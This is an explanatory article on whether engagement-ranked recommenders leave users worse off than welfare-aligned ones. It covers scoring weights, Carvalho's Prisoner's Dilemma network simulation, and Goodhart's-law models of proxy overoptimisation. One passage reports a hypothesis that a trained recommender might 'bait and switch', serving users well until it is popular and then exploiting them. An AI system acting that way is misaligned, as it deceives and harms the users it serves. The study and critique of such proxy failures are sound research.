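# Do engagement-maximising recommenders serve users worse than recommenders aligned to their welfare?

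## What engagement, welfare and an aligned recommender mean

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects or ranks items for a person, such as posts in a social media feed, videos on YouTube's home page, films on Netflix, products in a shop or accounts to follow. Most large recommenders rank items mainly by how likely the person is to click, watch, share or come back. Critics argue that this serves people worse than ranking for their welfare would. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "engagement", "welfare" and "worse" mean, and writers use all three words in more than one way.

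### How a feed gets its order

A platform holds far more items than anyone could look at. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure for choosing among them. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then quickly picks out a few hundred to a few thousand candidates for the user, scores each one with a ranking model, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. Many platforms then rearrange the list to avoid filling it with posts on the same topic. The rule a system uses to decide what to show is its *policy*.

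The score is typically a weighted sum. A machine-learning model predicts how this user will respond to this item, and the platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = a × P(click) + b × P(like) + c × P(share) + d × (expected seconds of viewing)

Suppose a platform has two posts to show one reader, a clip of two celebrities quarrelling and a guide to fixing a bicycle. The numbers here are invented.

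| | Celebrity quarrel | Bicycle guide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Probability of a like | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a share | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Expected viewing time | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Score with weights 1, 1, 2 and 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Score with weights 0.2, 1, 10 and 0.002 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

With the first weights, clicks and viewing time count most, and the quarrel ranks first with a score of 0.77 (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.40). The second set makes a share worth ten likes and nearly ignores clicks, so the guide ranks first with about 0.56 (0.024 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.04). The reader and the predictions are the same in both cases. Both orderings rank by engagement, so "ranks by engagement" is a very incomplete description without the weights.

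X, formerly Twitter, publishes ranking code and describes its score as "a weighted combination of these predicted engagements". *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays the weights that a Business Insider reporter found in the August 2026 code: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A 10% chance of a like therefore adds 0.05 to a post's score, and a 1% chance of a copied link adds about 0.20. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the same code, the weights also compensate for rarity, because an uncommon action needs a large weight to affect the sum. The difference in weights therefore does not by itself show that X values a copied link forty times as much as a like.

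The weights also change often. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that by December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708. The weight on the prediction that a user will mark a post "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

### Engagement as a proxy

Engagement means observable behaviour such as clicks, watch time, shares or session length. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues add that platforms choose these behaviours because they expect them to correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. Engagement is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a designer optimises in place of the one that matters.

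Engagement can be a misleading proxy for what users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user might reply to an item out of anger, click on it just to find out what it is, or watch an addictive video out of temptation. They also think an explicit like is better evidence of value than a click.

Platforms have long known about the problem and have mostly responded by changing the proxy. Early recommenders that maximised clicks rewarded catchy headlines over the articles beneath them, so companies including Yahoo and Facebook began to count dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page. Dwell time has its own drawback. When Twitter released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the apparent absence of dwell time, arguing that people cannot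 help staring at trashy content they would never share. X's August 2026 code does count it, with a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second, compared with 0.5 for a like. Because likes are rare, dwell time can still add more to the score: on raw arithmetic, ten expected seconds add 0.04, while a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025.

An *engagement maximiser* is a recommender whose policy makes some stated measure of engagement as high as possible. This is an idealisation, since X subtracts points for posts it predicts a user will reject, and other platforms mix in signals such as the credibility of a source. Ranking item by item gives each user the most engaging item right now, but may do badly at maximising that user's engagement over a year if people get fed up and leave.

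### Where the question came from

In a May 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon wrote that the big recommenders optimise for numbers "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They estimated that people spent roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If aligned recommenders made that time even 1% better, they reasoned, the gain would be a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% was a guess that they called conservative, and Vendrov reported very low confidence in the importance scores they based on such figures.

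The essay also attributed addiction, damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation to recommenders. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the evidence in the comments and found little support for this. Two of the four links led to news articles, one to a paper on what users believed the Facebook algorithm did, and one to a paper on phones in general, where email could just as easily have caused the harm. Shah was unconvinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem. Vendrov came to agree with much of this, and in October 2021 a note was added to the essay acknowledging that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative". The authors kept their main argument, which did not depend on those harms.

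Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, apply the *value alignment problem* from AI research to recommenders. The general problem is to make a system's behaviour match the values of whoever it acts for. For recommenders, this means matching recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. In the cases they studied, companies worked reactively. They noticed a bad category of content such as clickbait, trained a classifier on human-labelled examples of it, and adjusted the ranking. Fixing one problem this way can create another. For instance, switching from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, call for a shift from optimising engagement to benefiting people.

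### What welfare can mean

In this comparison, an *aligned recommender* is one whose policy maximises a stated measure of welfare. Welfare is how well off people are by the standard a study uses, and studies use quite different standards.

Vendrov and Nixon had in mind what users would want to do on reflection, "if they had more information and more time to deliberate". Nobody observes this directly. Stray and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a platform could show users a summary of the past month's recommendations and their own habits, give them time to think, and ask how well these matched their goals. Many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. But reflection has its own biases. Shah worried that people asked to deliberate would remove all the "unvirtuous fun" and then find they no longer wanted to use the product.

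Companies more often rely on surveys. Facebook has asked users whether posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks viewers how satisfied they were with earlier recommendations. Only a tiny fraction of users see these questions, so platforms train models to predict from behaviour how everyone else would have answered. A survey answer is a *stated preference*, something a person says they want or value, and it need not involve much reflection. Someone who says a video was worth their time right after watching it may think otherwise at the end of the month.

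Other writers consider society as well as the individual user. A navigation app can please every driver while sending heavy traffic through a quiet neighbourhood whose residents may never have used it. Even when only users count, someone has to decide how to combine their welfare. In *Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz construct a case in which one user gets a slightly worse match so that three others can keep a creator they like. This raises total welfare, but whether it is the best policy depends on the welfare function chosen.

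The same feed can meet one of these standards and fail another. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values, using a standard list of 19, and examined their feeds. X's engagement-ranked feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. The team built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by the user's stated values, but Epstein warned that it might do little more than echo personal tastes. Such a feed would score well on stated preference but could score badly on measures of social division.

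The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues describes a harder case, in which a user asks for dieting videos and the platform can infer that the user has an eating disorder. If those videos lead to bad outcomes for people with that condition, a recommender that grants the request satisfies the user's stated preference but is bad for their health.

### Three comparisons

People who say that engagement maximisers are bad for users may be making any of three claims. They may mean that users would be better off under the aligned recommender. They may mean that users would be better off under a *baseline*, a simple alternative such as a chronological feed, random items or no recommendations. Or they may mean that users end up badly off in absolute terms.

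Two commenters on Vendrov and Nixon's essay judged recommenders against different baselines. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender guaranteed that people would prefer its suggestions to films drawn at random, and concluded that the system was already aligned in this basic sense. Another reader replied that YouTube's recommendations took up more time than they wanted to spend there, so they had been trying to switch them off. The engineer was comparing recommendations with random items, while the other reader was comparing them with no recommendations. Both could be right, and neither comment shows how much better an aligned recommender would do.

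The answers can differ within a single study. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulated a small society in which about 52% of members ended up cooperating under a stand-in for the aligned recommender, 6% under a stand-in for the engagement maximiser and none under a simple local rule. The stand-in for the engagement maximiser therefore did far worse than the aligned one, slightly better than the local rule, and poorly in absolute terms.

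The *welfare gap* is welfare under the aligned recommender minus welfare under the engagement maximiser. Here it is 46 percentage points of cooperation. Its units depend on the study, so gaps from different studies are hard to compare.

### Why the aligned optimum cannot lose by its own measure

Part of the first comparison needs no evidence. Take some set of policies that a platform could run, and let W be the chosen measure of welfare. The aligned recommender is by definition the policy in the set with the highest W. The engagement maximiser is also in the set. Therefore

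W(aligned) ≥ W(engagement)

and this holds for any measure, any platform and any population of users. A simulation that compares the true optimum with the engagement maximiser and finds the optimum ahead has confirmed a piece of arithmetic. The same reasoning puts the aligned recommender at or above any baseline in the set. It gives no ordering between the engagement maximiser and the baseline, so that comparison is open to evidence from the start.

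The inequality leaves the size of the gap open. The gap is zero when the policy that maximises engagement also maximises welfare, and small when that policy comes close to doing so. The two measures only need to agree about which policies are best. The gap is also small when the choice of policy hardly affects welfare, for example because all the available items are about equally good or because users ignore the recommendations. Users can still be badly off when the gap is small, because if all the items are poor, even the aligned recommender will serve them poorly.

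An aligned recommender is guaranteed to do at least as well as an engagement maximiser only if both choose from the same policies, the comparison uses the measure that the aligned one maximises, and the aligned one is optimal on that measure. A recommender that is optimal for survey satisfaction can lose to an engagement maximiser on political knowledge. Trained recommenders are also often not optimal. In Carvalho's ten-person network, a policy trained for cooperation on a larger network beat every policy trained on the small one, so the "aligned" policies trained on the small network were not the best available.

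Real platforms cannot observe W, so they have to estimate it. Clicks are plentiful, but survey answers are scarcer by many orders of magnitude. Suppose the estimate of W is wrong by at most e for any policy, and the platform picks the policy with the highest estimate. That policy's true welfare can fall short of the optimum by as much as 2e, because the platform may have overrated it by e and underrated the best policy by e. An aligned recommender built this way is certain to beat the engagement maximiser only if the engagement maximiser falls short of the optimum by more than 2e. If that gap is 5 points and errors are at most 2, the aligned recommender wins, because it falls short by at most 4. If errors can reach 4 points, it could fall short by 8, and users might be better off with the engagement maximiser.

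## A simulated network where the engagement maximiser usually did worse

In a simulation, the researcher defines welfare and can measure it exactly at any time instead of estimating it. Carvalho used this to compare an aligned recommender with an engagement maximiser in a small artificial society, where both recommend people to connect with. The 2022 paper condenses a master's thesis from October 2021. The thesis includes result tables that the paper omits, and some of them affect how strongly the results support the main finding.

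### The network and its rules

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, had built the underlying model to explain how cooperation survives among people with many acquaintances. Each user is either a cooperator or a defector, and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with every neighbour, meaning every user they have a tie to. The user's payoff from one neighbour is:

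| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| User cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| User defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the neighbour does. But two cooperators earn one point each, while two defectors earn nothing. The temptation to cheat, T, is 2 and the payoff for being cheated, S, is −1. Santos and colleagues found these values the hardest for cooperation in the range they tried.

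A user's score is their total payoff across all neighbours. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour scores 3 − 1 = 2, while a defector with the same neighbours scores 6.

The simulation moves in small steps. At each one it picks a random user A and one of A's neighbours, B. In a copying step, A takes over B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (B's score − A's score)))

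The constant β sets how strongly scores affect copying. If B is 10 points ahead and β = 0.1, the exponential is exp(−1), or about 0.37, so A copies B with probability 0.73. With β = 0.005, it is exp(−0.05), or about 0.95, and the probability falls to 0.51. Users then copy almost at random, and better strategies spread only because there are so many steps.

In a rewiring step, A keeps the tie if B cooperates. If B defects, A wants a new neighbour instead. A's chance of getting one follows the same formula with the two scores swapped, so the better-off user tends to win. If A loses and is a cooperator, the tie stays as it was. If both are defectors and A loses, B drops A and finds someone else. (Carvalho prints the copying formula for both kinds of step, which would favour the worse-off user. This is probably a slip in the text, since Carvalho's runs of the original model reproduced the 2006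 results.)

W is the ratio of how often users rewire to how often they copy. With 1,000 users, 30 ties each and β = 0.005, Santos and colleagues found that cooperators wiped out defectors only when W was above about 4. Carvalho trained recommenders at W = 1, where rewiring and copying are equally common and cooperation is far from assured.

Under the original model's local rule, A's new neighbour is a random neighbour of B. Carvalho instead used a recommender that can pick anyone in the network and has access to everyone's strategy and number of ties.

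### What the two recommenders maximise

The aligned recommender's reward is the share of users who cooperate at the end of a run. The engagement maximiser's reward is the number of times users ask for a new neighbour during the run. Carvalho describes this as user retention and likens it to time spent on a website, but users in the model can't leave or come back, so it only counts requests.

The share of cooperators is a decent measure of how well off the society is. Each cooperator adds a net one point for every tie they have, so the total payoff equals the number of ties that cooperators hold and is highest when everyone cooperates. When only some people cooperate, the share can misstate the payoff. For example, it understates the payoff if a few cooperators hold most of the ties. The thesis tables give shares but not payoffs.

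The two rewards also differ in timing. Requests add up over the whole run, but welfare is measured only in the final state. If a society cooperates for most of the run and then collapses, its earlier cooperation adds nothing to the welfare reward.

### Training the policies

Carvalho trained both recommenders with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Each recommender tries out recommendations, and PPO raises the probability of those that earned more reward than expected, while limiting how much the recommender can change in one update. Once trained, the recommender scores every user in the network and recommends the one with the highest score.

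Two kinds of neural network scored the candidates. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) uses each candidate's strategy and number of ties, the same facts about the user who is asking, and a summary of the whole network. A graph attention network (GAT) also uses the candidate's neighbours and learns how much weight to give each, which makes it more flexible but slower to train.

For comparison, Carvalho ran nine fixed rules. Each recommends cooperators, defectors or anyone, and picks from that group the users with the fewest ties, those with the most ties, or users at random. Carvalho also ran two baselines, the local rule and a null policy that never creates a new tie.

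The next table shows, for each network size, the trained policy that did best on its own reward, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Users | β | Neighbours each | Aligned: cooperators | Aligned: requests | Engagement: cooperators | Engagement: requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.64 | 27 | 0.15 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.74 | 482 | 0.51 | 577 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 28 | 0.89 | 1,971 | 0.03 | 5,050 |
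| 500 | 0.005 | 30 | 0.68 | 7,901 | none reported | none reported |

The welfare gap is 49 percentage points with 10 users, 23 with 30 and 85 with 100. With 10 users, the engagement policy recommended defectors about nine times out of ten. Carvalho reports no policy trained for engagement with 500 users. The evidence for a conflict between engagement and welfare at that size comes from the fixed rules, among which those that recommend cooperators produced more cooperation and fewer requests.

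Training went much better for the aligned policies. No GAT policy converged with 100 or 500 users. After some changes to the architecture, the aligned MLP converged at 100 users, "but no others". The MLP trained for engagement on 100 users drew 3,331 requests, fewer than the 4,118 from recommending people at random. The 5,050 requests in the table came from a policy trained on 10 users that happened to transfer well. Carvalho's untested guess is that cooperation is easier to learn because the policy has access to who is cooperating, whereas the number of requests appears only as a reward at the end. The published learning curves average only the three best training runs for each set-up, which makes training look more dependable than it was.

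The weak training matters because a policy trained for engagement may not come close to maximising it. When Carvalho moved the engagement policy trained on 30 users to the network of 100, 89% of users ended up cooperating, as many as under the best aligned policy. But the transferred policy was far from maximising engagement, drawing 1,859 requests, the fewest in the table. It had learned to recommend well-connected cooperators, which in the larger network was the best fixed rule for cooperation and the worst for engagement.

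The printed standard deviations can't be used to judge how reliable the averages are. With 30 users, for example, the local rule has an average cooperator share of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.328, but a share between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 0.21.

### Why 30 users were different

With 30 users, the best engagement policy left an average of 51% of users cooperating. It recommended cooperators 90% of the time, close to the aligned policy's 96%. The policies differed more clearly in which cooperators they recommended. Those recommended by the engagement policy had about 12 ties on average, and those recommended by the aligned policy had about 7.

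A run stops early only when all users have the same strategy, and the average run under this policy stopped after 1,510 of a possible 3,000 steps. So at least about half the runs must have ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, and the 51% does not mean that a typical society was evenly split.

The stopping rule explains why a policy trained to collect requests would recommend cooperators at all, even though users only ask for a new neighbour when their current one defects. The number of requests is the length of the run multiplied by the rate of requests, and a society that turns to defection makes requests quickly but its run soon ends. The thesis figures make it possible to separate run length from request rate for the null policy, which creates no ties, and for the rule that recommends random cooperators.

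| Users | Steps, null policy | Steps, random cooperators | Requests per step, null policy | Requests per step, random cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 112 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 474 | 1,658 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 4,731 | 9,513 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 28,113 | 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

Recommending cooperators roughly halved the rate of requests at every size. What changed was how much longer the run lasted. With 30 users it lasted 3.5 times as long, which more than made up for the lower rate. With 100 users it lasted twice as long, and that was not quite enough. With 10 users everything was over in about 100 steps whatever the recommender did. With 500, even the null policy's runs came close to the limit of 30,000 steps, so there was little extra time to gain. (These step counts need some caution. At W = 1 only half of all steps should offer a chance to rewire, so rates above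 0.5 do not fit the model as described. The comparison within each row still works if the counting was the same for both policies.)

The exception seems to have been more than a chance result of training, because in the network of 30, all three fixed rules that recommend cooperators drew more requests (484 to 530) than the three that recommend defectors (264 to 301). The GAT policy trained for engagement in the same network ended with no cooperators, but it was a poor engagement maximiser, drawing only 329 requests, fewer than random recommendations did.

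Carvalho changed β, the number of neighbours and the step limit along with the number of users, so the results don't show that engagement and welfare agree in groups of about 30. Santos and colleagues had found that cooperators need faster rewiring to win when β is higher or when people have more neighbours. Going from 30 users to 100, β falls to a tenth of its value, which helps cooperators, while the number of neighbours more than triples, which hurts them. Someone would have to vary one of these at a time to learn what effect size has. Santos and colleagues also vouched for their results only in populations above 500, so the three smaller networks are outside the range where anyone had checked the original model.

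The stopping rule is artificial too. The simulation ends once every user is a defector. If it continued, every tie would lead to a defector and users would keep asking for new neighbours for ever, which would be ideal for an engagement maximiser. Carvalho acknowledges that ending the run there limits the incentive to promote defection. A real platform might face a similar limit if unhappy users gave up on it.

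### What "not always" refers to

According to the abstract, engagement maximisers "generally lead to worse outcomes than aligned recommenders but not always". Later, in the analysis, Carvalho instead leaves open whether engagement maximisers are bad for society, but holds that aligned recommenders do better either way.

The second version fits the results better. In the network of 30, the supposed exception, the engagement policy still finished 23 points behind the aligned one. It was an exception only because half the users cooperated, which is a lot for this model, where none did under the null policy. At every network size where both kinds of policy were trained, the policy with the most requests had clearly fewer cooperators than the best aligned policy. The true aligned optimum cannot lose on its own measure, so the informative result is how much the gap varied, from 23 points to 85.

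### Requests as a sign of dissatisfaction

The most serious objection to the model, which Carvalho raises in the thesis, is about what it counts as engagement. Users ask for a recommendation only when they have a tie to a defector, so the chance of a request in a rewiring step is the chance that a randomly chosen neighbour defects. More cooperation therefore means fewer requests at any given moment, which gives an engagement maximiser a built-in reason to favour defectors.

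The null policy never gives anyone a new neighbour, yet with 500 users it drew 21,665 requests, more than any of the nine fixed rules and nearly three times as many as the best aligned policy. Only the local rule drew more, with 22,505, but its runs averaged 76,570 steps when the stated limit was 30,000. Within that limit, the null policy therefore ranked highest on engagement.

Carvalho argues in defence that people do look for recommendations because they are dissatisfied with what they have, and that the network of 30 shows an engagement policy need not promote defectors. The first point is fair for some services. People on a dating app stop asking for suggestions once they have found someone, so the company may earn more from matches that fail. The point is much less convincing for a feed of videos or posts, where people also click on things because they like them. For those products,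 researchers would have to measure whether engagement rises or falls with welfare, whereas this model assumes the answer.

### Letting users switch recommender

In the experiments so far, everyone had to use the same recommender. Carvalho then gave each of 1,000 users their own recommender and let them change it. From time to time, a user compares scores with a neighbour and may copy the neighbour's recommender. The formula is the same as for copying strategies, but β is ten times higher because switching had a negligible effect at 0.005. Each recommender can suggest only people who use it.

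Carvalho used fixed rules instead of trained policies because training on 1,000 users would have taken too much computation. The stand-in for the aligned recommender suggests random cooperators. The stand-in for the engagement maximiser suggests random users of any kind, because that rule drew the most requests of those tried at this size. Most studies use random recommendations as a baseline instead. In the 1,000-user network, Carvalho also tested one policy that had been trained for engagement on 10 users, and it drew fewer requests than any other policy.

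| Recommenders in use | Final share of cooperators | Share still using the initial majority's recommender | Requests | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned alone | 0.52 | – | 34,542 | 100,000 |
| Engagement alone | 0.06 | – | 71,487 | 99,819 |
| Local rule alone | 0.00 | – | 33,934 | 53,428 |
| 10% engagement, 90% local rule | 0.00 | 0.93 | 39,301 | 59,731 |
| 10% aligned, 90% local rule | 0.36 | 0.43 | 225,245 | 544,231 |
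| 10% aligned, 90% engagement | 0.47 | 0.44 | 417,636 | 989,540 |
| 10% mixed, 90% local rule | 0.43 | 0.23 | 277,428 | 684,760 |

When 10% of users started with the aligned recommender and the rest with the engagement stand-in, the aligned share grew to 56%, and 47% of users ended up cooperating. When the engagement stand-in started as the minority, its share fell slightly, from 10% to about 7%. According to a caption in the thesis, both recommenders gained share against the local rule, but this is inconsistent with the numbers. On its own, the engagement stand-in still beat the local rule by 6 points.

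Carvalho gives a limit of 100,000 steps for all competition runs, but the mixed runs with an aligned recommender lasted 540,000 to 990,000 steps on average. These running times, which are in the thesis but not the paper, explain how one request count could reach 417,636, which would be impossible in 100,000 steps. Per step, the population with an aligned minority and an engagement majority made 0.42 requests, compared with 0.35 for the aligned rule alone and 0.72 for the engagement stand-in alone.

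The longer runs also make the cooperation figures harder to compare. Every run of the aligned rule alone stopped at 100,000 steps with the population still divided, and so did nearly all the runs of the engagement stand-in. Their cooperation shares of 0.52 and 0.06 might have risen or fallen in another 900,000 steps. It seems safe to say that a rule recommending cooperators can spread from a small minority when people imitate better-off neighbours, but it is less clear how much competition itself improves outcomes.

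Carvalho concludes that competition generally leaves the society better off than a single engagement maximiser would. This holds for three of the four mixtures in the table, all of which include a rule that recommends cooperators (one of the four rules in the mixed minority). In the fourth, cooperation died out. The result supports letting people choose a better recommender where one exists, but it is not evidence that competition would produce one.

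Recommenders that follow fixed rules also cannot change their behaviour once they become popular. Carvalho expected that a recommender trained under competition might learn to "bait and switch", serving people well until most of them use it and exploiting them afterwards. The experiments did not test this.

### Related experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between the two trained recommenders. Later simulations in the same tradition have focused on raising cooperation. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to guide rewiring in Prisoner's Dilemma networks. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) keeps the copying formula but trains a planner to hand out shared resources rather than recommend new neighbours.

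*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test with real people. Participants played 15 rounds of a cooperation game for real money in groups of 16. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10, the same two-to-one ratio of benefit to cost as in Carvalho's game. A planner, trained on simulated players to maximise cooperation, recommended which ties to make or break, and players could refuse.

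The groups started by cooperating 69.5% of the time on average. By the last round the rate was 77.7% with the trained planner, 61.2% with a rule that clustered cooperators together, 57.0% with random recommendations and 42.8% in networks that never changed. Carvalho also uses random recommendations as a stand-in for engagement, so the trained planner and random conditions roughly match two rows of the competition table. The difference between them was about 21 points with people and 46 in the simulation. McKee and colleagues had no planner trained for engagement.

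In the thesis's early tests of simple rules, Carvalho was surprised to find that matching cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors led to cooperation more slowly than random recommendations did. The suggested reason was that segregated defectors have no cooperators to copy. The planner trained by McKee and colleagues avoided this segregation. It broke up ties between defectors and moved them into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, even though defectors still earned at least as much on average as cooperators.

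## How far a click count can stand in for value

Carvalho's simulation made engagement count against welfare by design. On most feeds, posts with more clicks are probably better on average, but whether always recommending the most clickable posts serves people well depends on what drives clicks besides the posts' value.

The worry that a click count may not stand in for value goes back to Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Goodhart's law* is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is too strong as a general rule, and a simple model shows when it holds.

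### When higher scores still mean better items

Write the score of an item as

score = value + error

where value is how good the item is for the user, and error is everything else that affects the score, such as a misleading thumbnail. Suppose that value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

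expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Both variances are 1, so an item that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and the other half of its score is luck. But an item that scores 6 has an expected value of 3, so it still makes sense to pick the item with the highest score.

The next table compares the top-scoring item with the item that is really best, for different numbers of items to choose from.

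| Items to choose from | Expected value of the top-scoring item | Expected value of the best item | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

A larger catalogue makes the engagement maximiser's users better off, but it also widens the gap between them and users of an aligned recommender, because the engagement maximiser delivers only 71% of the available value at every catalogue size.

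Expected value can keep growing with the score even when value and error depend on each other. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find this when both are normally distributed, assuming that value varies more than error. By their formula, the result requires only a positive correlation between score and value.

### When the error has the heavier tail

When errors are normally distributed, extreme ones are so rare that an item with a very high score is nearly always good as well as lucky. Suppose an item scores 10, and value and error both follow standard normal distributions. A value of 5 with an error of 5 is then about 72 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10.

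A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of a density proportional to exp(−√|x|). If value and error both follow this density, a score of 10 is nearly four times as likely to come from a value of 0 and an error of 10 as from 5 of each, because one extreme number is more likely than two fairly large ones. A very high score then comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, and usually from error if error has the heavier tail.

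Suppose, for example, that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error is always at least 0.1, and it exceeds any larger number x with probability (0.1/x)³, which is a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. The score looks like an excellent proxy, since the average error is only 0.15 and the correlation between score and value is 0.96.

| Items selected | Lowest score accepted | Average value |
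|---|---|---|
| All | – | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 560 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 89,000 | 5 | 0.56 |

Selecting items by click count helps a lot at first. Once the recommender is showing only roughly the top 8%, being more selective makes the average item it shows worse, and in the limit it does no better than choosing at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that expected value returns to the unselected average whenever the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, expected value grows without limit. They call the return to average "catastrophic", but a commenter on the earlier blog post objected that ending up where you started is not much of a catastrophe. The objection is fair if the baseline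 is random items, but users in the example lose nearly half the value they could have had from an aligned recommender.

For cases like this, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb of never selecting more narrowly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of items, where ρ is the correlation between score and value. With a correlation of 0.9 that means the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. No feed that picks a few posts out of thousands could meet this standard. The rule is very rough, however. In the example above, it would stop at the top 30%, although average value keeps rising until about the top 8%.

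They also find that the problem disappears if value has a heavier tail than the error. When a few items are worth far more than the rest and the error is modest, the correlation between score and value among the top-scoring items approaches 1.

### Two definitions of "strong"

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these outcomes by the correlation between score and value among only the top-scoring items. Goodhart's law is *weak* if this correlation is close to zero, so pushing the score higher is useless, and *strong* if it is negative, so higher scores go with worse items. They also describe an *infinite* form, in which expected value falls without limit.

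Majka and El-Mhamdi look at expected value instead. In their *benign* form, the correlation goes to zero but expected value still goes to its maximum. In the *weak* form, expected value stays below some level short of the maximum. In the *strong* form, expected value goes to its minimum. They treat this form as equivalent to "strong" in the 2024 paper, but the two definitions can classify the same case differently.

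| Value | Error | Expected value as selection tightens | 2024 definitions | 2025 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Grows without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
| No lower limit | Heaviest tail for the worst items | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

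In the third row, the power-law example, the correlation turns negative because the larger the error an item needs to pass a cutoff, the more its error tends to exceed that minimum. Suppose the recommender accepts only scores of 5 or more. An item with a value of 1 needs an error of at least 4, and accepted items of this value score 7 on average. An item with a value of 0 needs an error of at least 5, and accepted items of this value average 7.5. The worthless items that are accepted therefore score higher on average. But this negative correlation doesn't make users worse off than under random selection, so a reader told that a platform faces "strong" Goodhart effects needs to know which definition the writer is using.

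### Errors that depend on the item

Selecting by a proxy can give lower expected value than selecting at random only if the proxy's error depends on value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but has the heaviest tail for the worst items. Someone checking the proxy for bias would find none, yet expected value falls without limit as selection tightens. Clickbait might be a little like this, if bad posts occasionally attract enormous numbers of clicks and good ones never do.

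Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of strong Goodhart also has larger errors for less valuable items. Oddly, with a lighter-tailed error, expected value falls faster as the cutoff for acceptance rises. Suppose value averages 1 and the recommender accepts only items scoring above ten times the smallest possible error. The accepted items have an expected value of about 0.01 if the error's density falls as the third power of its size, and about 0.001 if it falls as the fourth.

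Errors can also cause trouble by being too small in the wrong place. Kwa and colleagues consider standard normal values, where items within one standard deviation of the mean have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other items have no error at all. If every item had the larger error, expected value would grow without limit. With accurate scores for the best items it levels off, because overrated mediocre items crowd out the excellent ones. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, since the items near the top of the noisy range need the least luck to score highly. The point stands either way.)

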